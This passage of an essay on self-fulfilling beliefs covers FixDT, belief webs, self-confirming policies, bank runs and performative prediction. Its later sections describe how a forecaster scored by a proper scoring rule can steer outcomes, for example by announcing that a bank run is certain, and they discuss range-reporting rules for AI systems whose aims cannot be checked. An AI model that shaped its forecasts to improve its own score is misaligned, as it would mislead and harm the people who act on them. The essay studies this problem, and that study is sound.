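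The example also shows why attraction matters. If the switch used the wiring that makes 0.5 attracting, the agent's combined map would have only one fixed point, at even odds for both switches. Both hypotheses predict even odds there, so the agent would have no choice to make and would learn nothing.

Kosoy's agent starts with only two hypotheses, one of them true, and the calculation covers only this example. Nobody has proved more generally that an agent using FixDT will learn what it controls. Demski gives informal reasons for pessimism but doesn't prove that learning is impossible. The established results are more basic. A continuous map has a fixed point, and choosing the best fixed point gives the same result as ordinary choice when acts simply follow credences.

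### Pushing on a goal

The agent must also find all the fixed points before choosing the best one, which would be hopeless for a person with millions of interconnected beliefs. A later proposal, the belief-web model, tries to avoid this search. It describes an agent as a web of beliefs in which each belief is roughly consistent with its neighbours, though the whole web may contain contradictions. As in FixDT, an action is a belief that comes true because the agent holds it.

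On this model, a person who is convinced that training is a good idea may still put it off because she doesn't believe that she is someone who acts on good ideas. A former alcoholic who thinks of himself as a sober person and celebrates each anniversary of his sobriety strengthens his prediction that he won't drink. He faces a question like Ramsey's "Shall I be able to keep it up?", except that his answer helps determine whether he will.

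The model's author also wants to explain goals, and first considers the approach of active inference, which treats a goal as an artificially high credence. Imagine a runner with a race next month. Her credence that she will win is 0.36 if she trains and 0.04 if she doesn't, and her credence that she will train is 0.25. Her overall credence in winning is therefore

0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12

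To represent her goal, we raise this credence to 0.28 and hold it there. If the two conditional credences stay the same, her credence in training, q, has to satisfy

q × 0.36 + (1 − q) × 0.04 = 0.28

This gives q = 0.75. If her credence in training is self-fulfilling, she has become three times as likely to train.

The paper finds two faults with this method. First, if the runner wants to win and has no reason not to train, she should train for certain, not with probability 0.75, a figure that depends on the arbitrary choice of 0.28. Second, the method fails if we set the goal too high. To make a credence of 0.5 in winning consistent, q would have to be about 1.44, which is impossible. The runner would have to change other beliefs instead, for example by exaggerating how much training helps, and this false belief would lead to more false beliefs.

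The proposed alternative is to push the credence in winning gently upwards without fixing its value. Such a push is called a drive, and evidence that holds other credences in place is called an anchor. The runner's experience of past races anchors her conditional credences of 0.36 and 0.04, but nothing anchors her credence in training, since any value would make itself true.

Suppose the drive is so weak that it can move an anchored credence by at most 0.001. Her credence that she will win if she trains might rise to 0.361. Her credence that she will train is not anchored, so it can rise to 1. She then trains, with a credence of about 0.36 that she will win, which is almost exactly right. The author suggests defining a fully rational agent as the limit in which drives become vanishingly weak compared with anchors, an idea credited to a researcher known as Davidad.

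If the runner also dislikes training, another drive will push her credence in training down. Training adds 0.32 to her chance of winning, so she will train if the drive towards winning is more than about three times as strong as the drive against training. Calculating expected value involves the same comparison, as long as both drives shrink in proportion.

The belief-web model is much less developed than FixDT. It has no complete formal definition, and its author presents the claims about drives as intuitions to make precise later. It also doesn't reduce wanting to believing, since the author thinks the drives in people are probably desires built in by evolution. Junker and colleagues could fairly repeat their complaint that the theory still contains desire under another name.

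Drives may also push on the wrong beliefs. The author suspects that belief webs choose as evidential decision theory recommends. If so, in the smoking gene case, a drive towards staying free of cancer would lower the agent's credence that she will smoke, because smoking is evidence of cancer, even though giving up wouldn't protect her. The web would need some further way to distinguish what an act causes from what it indicates.

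An agent moved only by weak drives may also get stuck. The robot with the S-shaped motor would, if its credence that the motor will run started near 0. A weak drive might raise that credence to 0.1, but the motor would then run only 3 percent of the time, and the evidence would lower the credence again. FixDT's search could jump straight to a credence of 1, provided the robot's map was right. A drive strong enough to raise the credence past 0.5 would also distort the robot's other beliefs. The author hopes that an agent could escape by exploring a better equilibrium in imagination and gradually shifting its credence there, but hasn't worked out how the agent would keep its present beliefs from interfering.

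## When does a belief confirm itself without being true or good?

The robot with the S-shaped motor never found out that it could run the motor, because acting on its belief never produced any evidence against it. The same can happen to an agent whose beliefs have no direct effect on the world. If she sees only the results of the acts her beliefs lead her to choose, she may hold a false belief for life. A self-fulfilling belief is true, but it can still be a bad one to hold if another belief would also have come true and left everyone better off.

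### The option she never tries

A commuter can go to work by train or by bus. She knows from long experience that the train is on time 60 percent of the time. She has never taken the bus. Her credence is 0.9 that it is on time half the time and 0.1 that it is on time 80 percent of the time. In fact the bus is on time 80 percent of the time. Her credence that tomorrow's bus will be on time is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53

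so she takes the train. After a thousand trips, about 600 trains have been on time, just as she expected. Nothing in that record tells her anything about the bus, so her credences about it haven't moved. She arrives late about 200 times more often than she would have by bus, and she has made no mistake in her reasoning.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, call a policy self-confirming if it meets two conditions:

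1. The policy is the best one available, given the agent's beliefs.
2. Those beliefs agree with the long-run data that the policy produces.

The second condition concerns only what the agent observes. The commuter has to be right about the train, but she can be wrong about the bus, and can even assign credence 0 to the truth about it. A patient agent may experiment at first, but experiments look less and less worthwhile as her beliefs settle, so she can end up in the same position.

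Their own example is an urn with 90 balls: 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow. A gambler who doesn't know the mix bets repeatedly on the colour of the next ball, and learns only whether she has won. If she keeps betting on green, she wins about 39 percent of the time, which is better than the third she would expect from an evenly mixed urn. She may well conclude that green is the most common colour and never discover that black would win half the time. This can happen because what she learns depends on how she bets. If someone showed her each ball after the draw, she could count the colours whichever one she bet on.

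Central banks can face the same problem. In one model of monetary policy, the bank observes inflation and unemployment but can't work out from them how its policy affects unemployment. It may keep inflation too high because it wrongly believes that this creates jobs, or it may hold inflation at zero because it wrongly believes that higher inflation wouldn't create any. Either policy can produce data that fit the belief behind it.

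Some agents who always pick what looks best are not at risk. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the exact condition. Learning how good any inferior option is must be enough to reveal that it is inferior. Otherwise, the agent can get stuck forever, though perhaps with low probability. The commuter doesn't meet this condition, because learning that the train is on time 60 percent of the time doesn't rule out that the bus is on time only 50 percent of the time. If she had known that one of the two services was on time 80 percent of the time, she would have learned from taking the train that she should switch.

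### Mistakes about what causes what

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents who are wrong about causes. The agent has credences over several causal models, each describing how some facts depend on others and on her actions. She is in a steady state if she chooses the act she judges best, counting the value of anything she might learn from it, and the result leaves her beliefs unchanged.

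In the paper's main example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe assigns a value of 9 to a day with the ritual and a sunrise, and expects a day without the ritual to be worth 0. So they perform the ritual, the sun rises, and their model has predicted correctly again. They could learn the truth by skipping the ritual once, but their model predicts that this would be a disaster.

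A false belief can also lead an agent to take an action that reveals the belief is false. A colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting this to improve his payoff from −2 to −1. People start breeding cobras to collect the bounty, many of the snakes escape, and his payoff is −5. The governor is as certain of his model as the tribe is of theirs, and he sees no more need to experiment than they do. He learns that he is wrong only because his model led him to offer the bounty, and the result happened to contradict it.

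Beliefs may also never settle. Suppose an agent is sure that one of two levers pays out 75 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay out half the time. If she keeps pulling the right-hand lever, she will eventually conclude from its poor record that the left-hand one is better. She switches, and in time she switches back for the same reason. Halpern and his colleagues show that she will go back and forth forever, because she never considers that the levers might be the same.

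### What exploration costs

The commuter can escape by taking the bus even though she expects it to be worse. Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers the expected value of one's choices, doesn't settle whether she should, because this evidence isn't free. Suppose she tries the bus for ten days and then keeps to whichever service looks better. By her present credences, she should expect 0.6 − 0.53 = 0.07 fewer punctual arrivals per bus trip, or 0.7 fewer over the ten days.

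She will switch if at least eight of the ten buses are on time. The probability of this is about 0.68 if the bus is the good one and 0.055 if it is the bad one, in which case she will switch by mistake. Her average gain on each later trip is therefore

0.1 × 0.68 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.055 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0086

The trial is worthwhile if she will make more than about 81 further trips, so she should do it if she expects to keep her job for another year, but not if she is moving house next month. Although the bus is better, there is a 32 percent chance that bad luck during the ten-day trial will send her back to the train. She might do better to ask a neighbour who takes the bus, because then her evidence wouldn't depend on her own choice.

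The tribe's case shows how much depends on whether the agent has any doubt. Suppose that a sunny day without the ritual would be worth 10, and that the tribe values each day at 99 percent of the day before. Performing the ritual for ever is worth 900. If they skip it once and the sun rises anyway, they can give it up and get 1,000. If the sun fails to rise that day, they lose 9 and go back to the ritual, which leaves them with 891. Skipping it is worthwhile if their credence c that the sun would rise anyway satisfies

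c × 1,000 + (1 − c) × 891 > 900

which means that c must be above about 0.08. But if they think that a single missed ritual would put out the sun for good, the 891 becomes 0 and c must be above 0.9. And if c is exactly 0, as Halpern and his colleagues assume, no amount of patience will make the test worthwhile.

Halpern and colleagues therefore consider an agent who suspects that all of her models may be wrong. She can't say what she is missing, but she assigns each act a probability of producing something she can't explain, and she guesses how much that discovery would be worth. This gives her a reason to explore, but in their model it matters mainly when her familiar options are poor, so a tribe content with 9 a day would probably keep doing what it already does.

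For governments, the consequences can be much worse than a few late arrivals. Battigalli and his co-authors see no easy solution, because a large experiment with a national economy can be enormously expensive, and a small one may not show what would happen on a large scale.

### Producing the evidence one relies on

The commuter's evidence about the train was sound, but in other cases an agent's own attitude corrupts the evidence. In *Epistemic Feedback Loops*, Hughes describes Camille, the intimidating head of a media company, who wishes the company were financially stable. She unknowingly pressures her finance officer into telling her that it is, and she believes him. Levi, who fears that his football teammates dislike him, unconsciously looks for signs that they like him and avoids signs that they don't. In a historical case, Stalin's fear of conspirators led officials to coerce confessions,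 which party leaders took as proof of a conspiracy.

Camille trusts her officer's report too much. Suppose her credence that the company is stable is 0.5, and she assumes that he would certainly report stability if it were stable and would do so only 10 percent of the time if it weren't. His report then raises her credence to about 0.91. But if he is so frightened that he would report stability 90 percent of the time even if the company were unstable, his report supports a credence of only about 0.53.

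Many philosophers think rationality concerns only how people respond to the evidence they have. Camille does well by that standard, and Hughes agrees that it would be odd for her to hear the report and not believe it. He thinks the fault lies in how she got the evidence. On his view, a way of getting evidence is faulty if someone who uses it and responds rationally could, even in normal circumstances, end up with a belief that isn't knowledge.

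This lets him distinguish Camille from Josie, who wants to be more comfortable, lies down on the sofa, and concludes that she is comfortable. Josie's wish also produces the evidence for her belief, but by making the belief true, as flipping a switch does. Camille's wish affects only what her officer says.

Exploring as the commuter does won't help Camille, since she could ask the same frightened officer every day and get the same answer. She needs a source that her wishes can't influence, such as an outside auditor, and she has to suspect that she needs one. If she knew that her wishes were shaping the officer's answer, his reassurance would stop being good evidence.

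### A bank that is safe if people think so

Merton's bank was sound until a rumour ruined it. Either "the bank is safe" or "the bank will fail" can turn out to be correct. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with £1,000 each. It holds £20,000 in cash and loans that will eventually bring in £90,000, so it can pay everyone if they wait. But if it has to sell the loans quickly, it gets only half their value.

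Suppose 30 people withdraw their money. The bank pays out its cash and sells £20,000 of loans to raise the other £10,000. The remaining £70,000 of loans exactly covers the other 70 depositors. If 31 people withdraw, the bank has to sell £22,000 of loans, which leaves £68,000 for 69 people. So a depositor who expects more than 30 withdrawals should withdraw too, and one who expects fewer should avoid the trouble and leave her money in the bank.

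Ten of the depositors need their money today whatever happens. If everyone expects ten withdrawals, only those ten withdraw and the bank survives. If everyone expects 100 withdrawals, all 100 withdraw. The bank can then raise only £65,000, so the first 65 people in the queue get their money back and the other 35 get nothing. Both expectations are fixed points, and the depositors' evidence about the bank's loans is the same in both cases. But the run destroys £45,000, the difference between what the loans were worth and what they sold for.

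No depositor can prevent a run by thinking more carefully. If she expects one, she is right, and withdrawing is her best response. A government can prevent it by guaranteeing deposits. People then have no reason to withdraw even if they expect others to, so the bad fixed point no longer exists.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

When a newspaper forecasts a bank run, its readers may act on the forecast and change what happens. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. Grunberg and Modigliani considered prices, and Simon considered election forecasts the same year.

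A theorem shows that at least one possible forecast would come true if announced publicly, provided that the outcome lies within fixed limits, as a share of the vote does, and depends continuously on the forecast.

For example, suppose a candidate would get 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support an underdog, so each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 costs her 0.2 points. If a pollster publishes the private prediction of 55, she gets 54. With a forecast of x, her share is

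55 − 0.2 × (x − 50)

This equals x when x is about 54.2, so the pollster can publish that figure and be right.

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it, and the pollster may not know how voters will react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make accurate forecasts just by publishing them and watching what happens. The proof doesn't require continuity, but the forecaster may have to randomise.

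In his example, the chance of an event is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 lower otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average. She will also do well on any test that treats almost identical forecasts almost identically.

Such forecasts may be nearly useless. Their expected inaccuracy by the Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible here. Forecasting 0 or 1 would lower it to 0.01, because the outcome would then almost certainly match the forecast. Accuracy on average is therefore a weak requirement when the forecaster influences the result.

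### The news network

Demski gives the example of a news network that reports on bank runs and knows its reports can cause or prevent them. The network applies FixDT to journalism by following two rules. It reports as accurately as it can, and if more than one report would be accurate, it chooses the one that leads to the fewest runs.

The second rule is easy to defend in the case of the bank with 100 depositors. Forecasts of ten withdrawals and of 100 would be equally accurate, so readers lose nothing if the network picks the first, and 35 of them keep their savings. The network can't avoid choosing, since any way of settling on a figure will favour one result over the other. But accuracy alone doesn't protect readers, because a network whose owner had bet on the bank's collapse could follow the first rule just as faithfully and forecast 100 withdrawals.

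In Demski's story, the network's good intentions don't help for long. On average, there are about 5 percent more runs than the network forecasts. If there are 20 runs this week and the reporters forecast 20 for the next, there will be about 21. If they then forecast 21, there will be about 22, and after ten weeks of this there will be about 33. Only a forecast of zero would be exactly right, but zero is a repelling fixed point, so a single stray run is enough to make the number start rising again.

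The executives therefore ask reporters to cut each forecast by 10 percent. After a week with 20 runs, the reporters forecast 18, and about 19 happen. If this continues, the number of weekly runs falls to about 11 after ten weeks. In this simple version, the cut doesn't make the forecasts less accurate, because the true figure is 5 percent above the forecast with or without the cut.

Demski objects that if the network adjusts its figures for effect, they are no longer really its probabilities, and the arguments for using probabilities no longer apply to them. Demski's second objection is that viewers who notice the cut can add the 10 percent back, which returns everyone to the original climb. This objection is more damaging in practice, because shading works only while the audience doesn't know about it. If the network instead chose among accurate forecasts, it could announce its rule openly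 and the forecast of ten withdrawals would still come true.

### Stable forecasts and the best forecasts

Machine learning researchers face the same questions, because their systems' predictions often affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines two standards for such predictions. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would do better on the data that result from using the original one. It is performatively optimal if no other prediction would do better when each is judged on the data it would produce. For a single credence with the Brier score, a stable prediction is a fixed point. The climber's credence of 0.5 was stable, but the optimal credences were 1 and 0, which made his chance of success 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

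The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even if the forecast has only a mild influence on the outcome. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.6 plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is about 0.633, which is also the chance it produces. The optimal forecast is 0.7, which produces a chance of only 0.65. It is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome a little more predictable, so its expected inaccuracy is 0.230 instead of 0.232. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing inaccuracy "steering", in contrast to learning.

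Optimal here means best for the forecaster's score, which can be terrible for everyone else. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a formula for a newspaper's influence on a bank run. If the newspaper's forecast is p, the chance of a run is

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Using the formula to calculate expected inaccuracy gives the following results:

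| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A newspaper that cared only about its score would announce that a bank run was certain, because that forecast has a lower expected inaccuracy than any other. The forecast is neither honest nor good for the depositors.

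Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the Brier score shares this problem with every scoring rule that rewards honesty in ordinary cases. For each such rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast isn't a fixed point, even though one exists. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, provided that the forecaster's influence is limited. They show that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes.

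If a forecaster aims for stability instead, she has no reason to exaggerate. She can reach a stable forecast by repeatedly replacing her forecast with the chance it produced, much as companies retrain a model on fresh data. But this doesn't always lead her to the best fixed point. In the newspaper's case, a first forecast of 0.5 leads down to 0.1, and a first forecast of 0.7 leads up to 0.9. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable prediction can be arbitrarily less accurate than the optimal one.

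As in the example of the commuter's train, a stable prediction can also keep an agent from seeing the alternatives. Perdomo and colleagues mention a lender that charges a high interest rate to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that certain applicants default 10 percent of the time at the low rate and 25 percent at the high rate, and that the lender charges the high rate whenever its forecast is above 15 percent. Forecasts of 10 and 25 percent are then both stable. If the lender starts at 25 percent, its records will match that forecast every year. If it also assumes that the interest rate doesn't affect defaults, its own policy prevents it from testing that false belief.

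### Answering with a range

Heitzig's proposal to report a range would take the choice among fixed points away from the forecaster, but a suitable rule for choosing the range is hard to find. One possible rule requires only that the chance of the event, after the announcement, lie somewhere in the reported set. In the newspaper example, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this condition. These sets don't overlap, so there is no single smallest set to report, and the forecaster would have to choose again. The whole range from 0 to 1 always meets the condition too, but it gives no information about the chance of the event.

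Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer. Someone who hears "between 0.1 and 0.3" may act as if the chance were 0.2. The set must contain exactly the chances that could result from readers adopting some part of it or none of it. One can build the set by starting with the chance if the forecaster stays silent, adding the chances that would result from announcing any part of the set so far, and repeating. This process never removes a value, and a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest set satisfying the condition exists. Their theorem, unlike the 1954 one, doesn't require continuity. If the forecast has no influence, the answer is a single number.

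If the answer has to be an unbroken range, and announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than some single value within it would, then the chance of a run without a forecast determines what the newspaper must report. It must report "0.1 to 0.3" if that chance is 0.3, and "0.7 to 0.9" if it is 0.7.

The second report shows a drawback of the proposal. A newspaper that was free to choose could have reported 0.1, and it would have been right. The rule stops a forecaster from picking the fixed point that suits it, but it also stops a well-meaning forecaster from preventing a run. The rule may still be worth adopting for an AI system whose aims nobody can check, but it is less attractive for Demski's network, whose aims are public and good.

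The rule also doesn't remove every choice, since somebody has to decide which rule to use. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every fixed point, not only those near the starting chance. In his example of the founder and her startup, this version gives "0.1 to 0.9", which treats all the possibilities equally, but she learns very little from it.

Both versions require knowledge of how people would react to answers the forecaster never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open question, because reactions can be observed only for the answer the forecaster gives. The forecaster knows as little about the effects of other answers as the commuter knows about the bus, and it could learn more only by announcing an answer it doesn't yet have reason to think is right.
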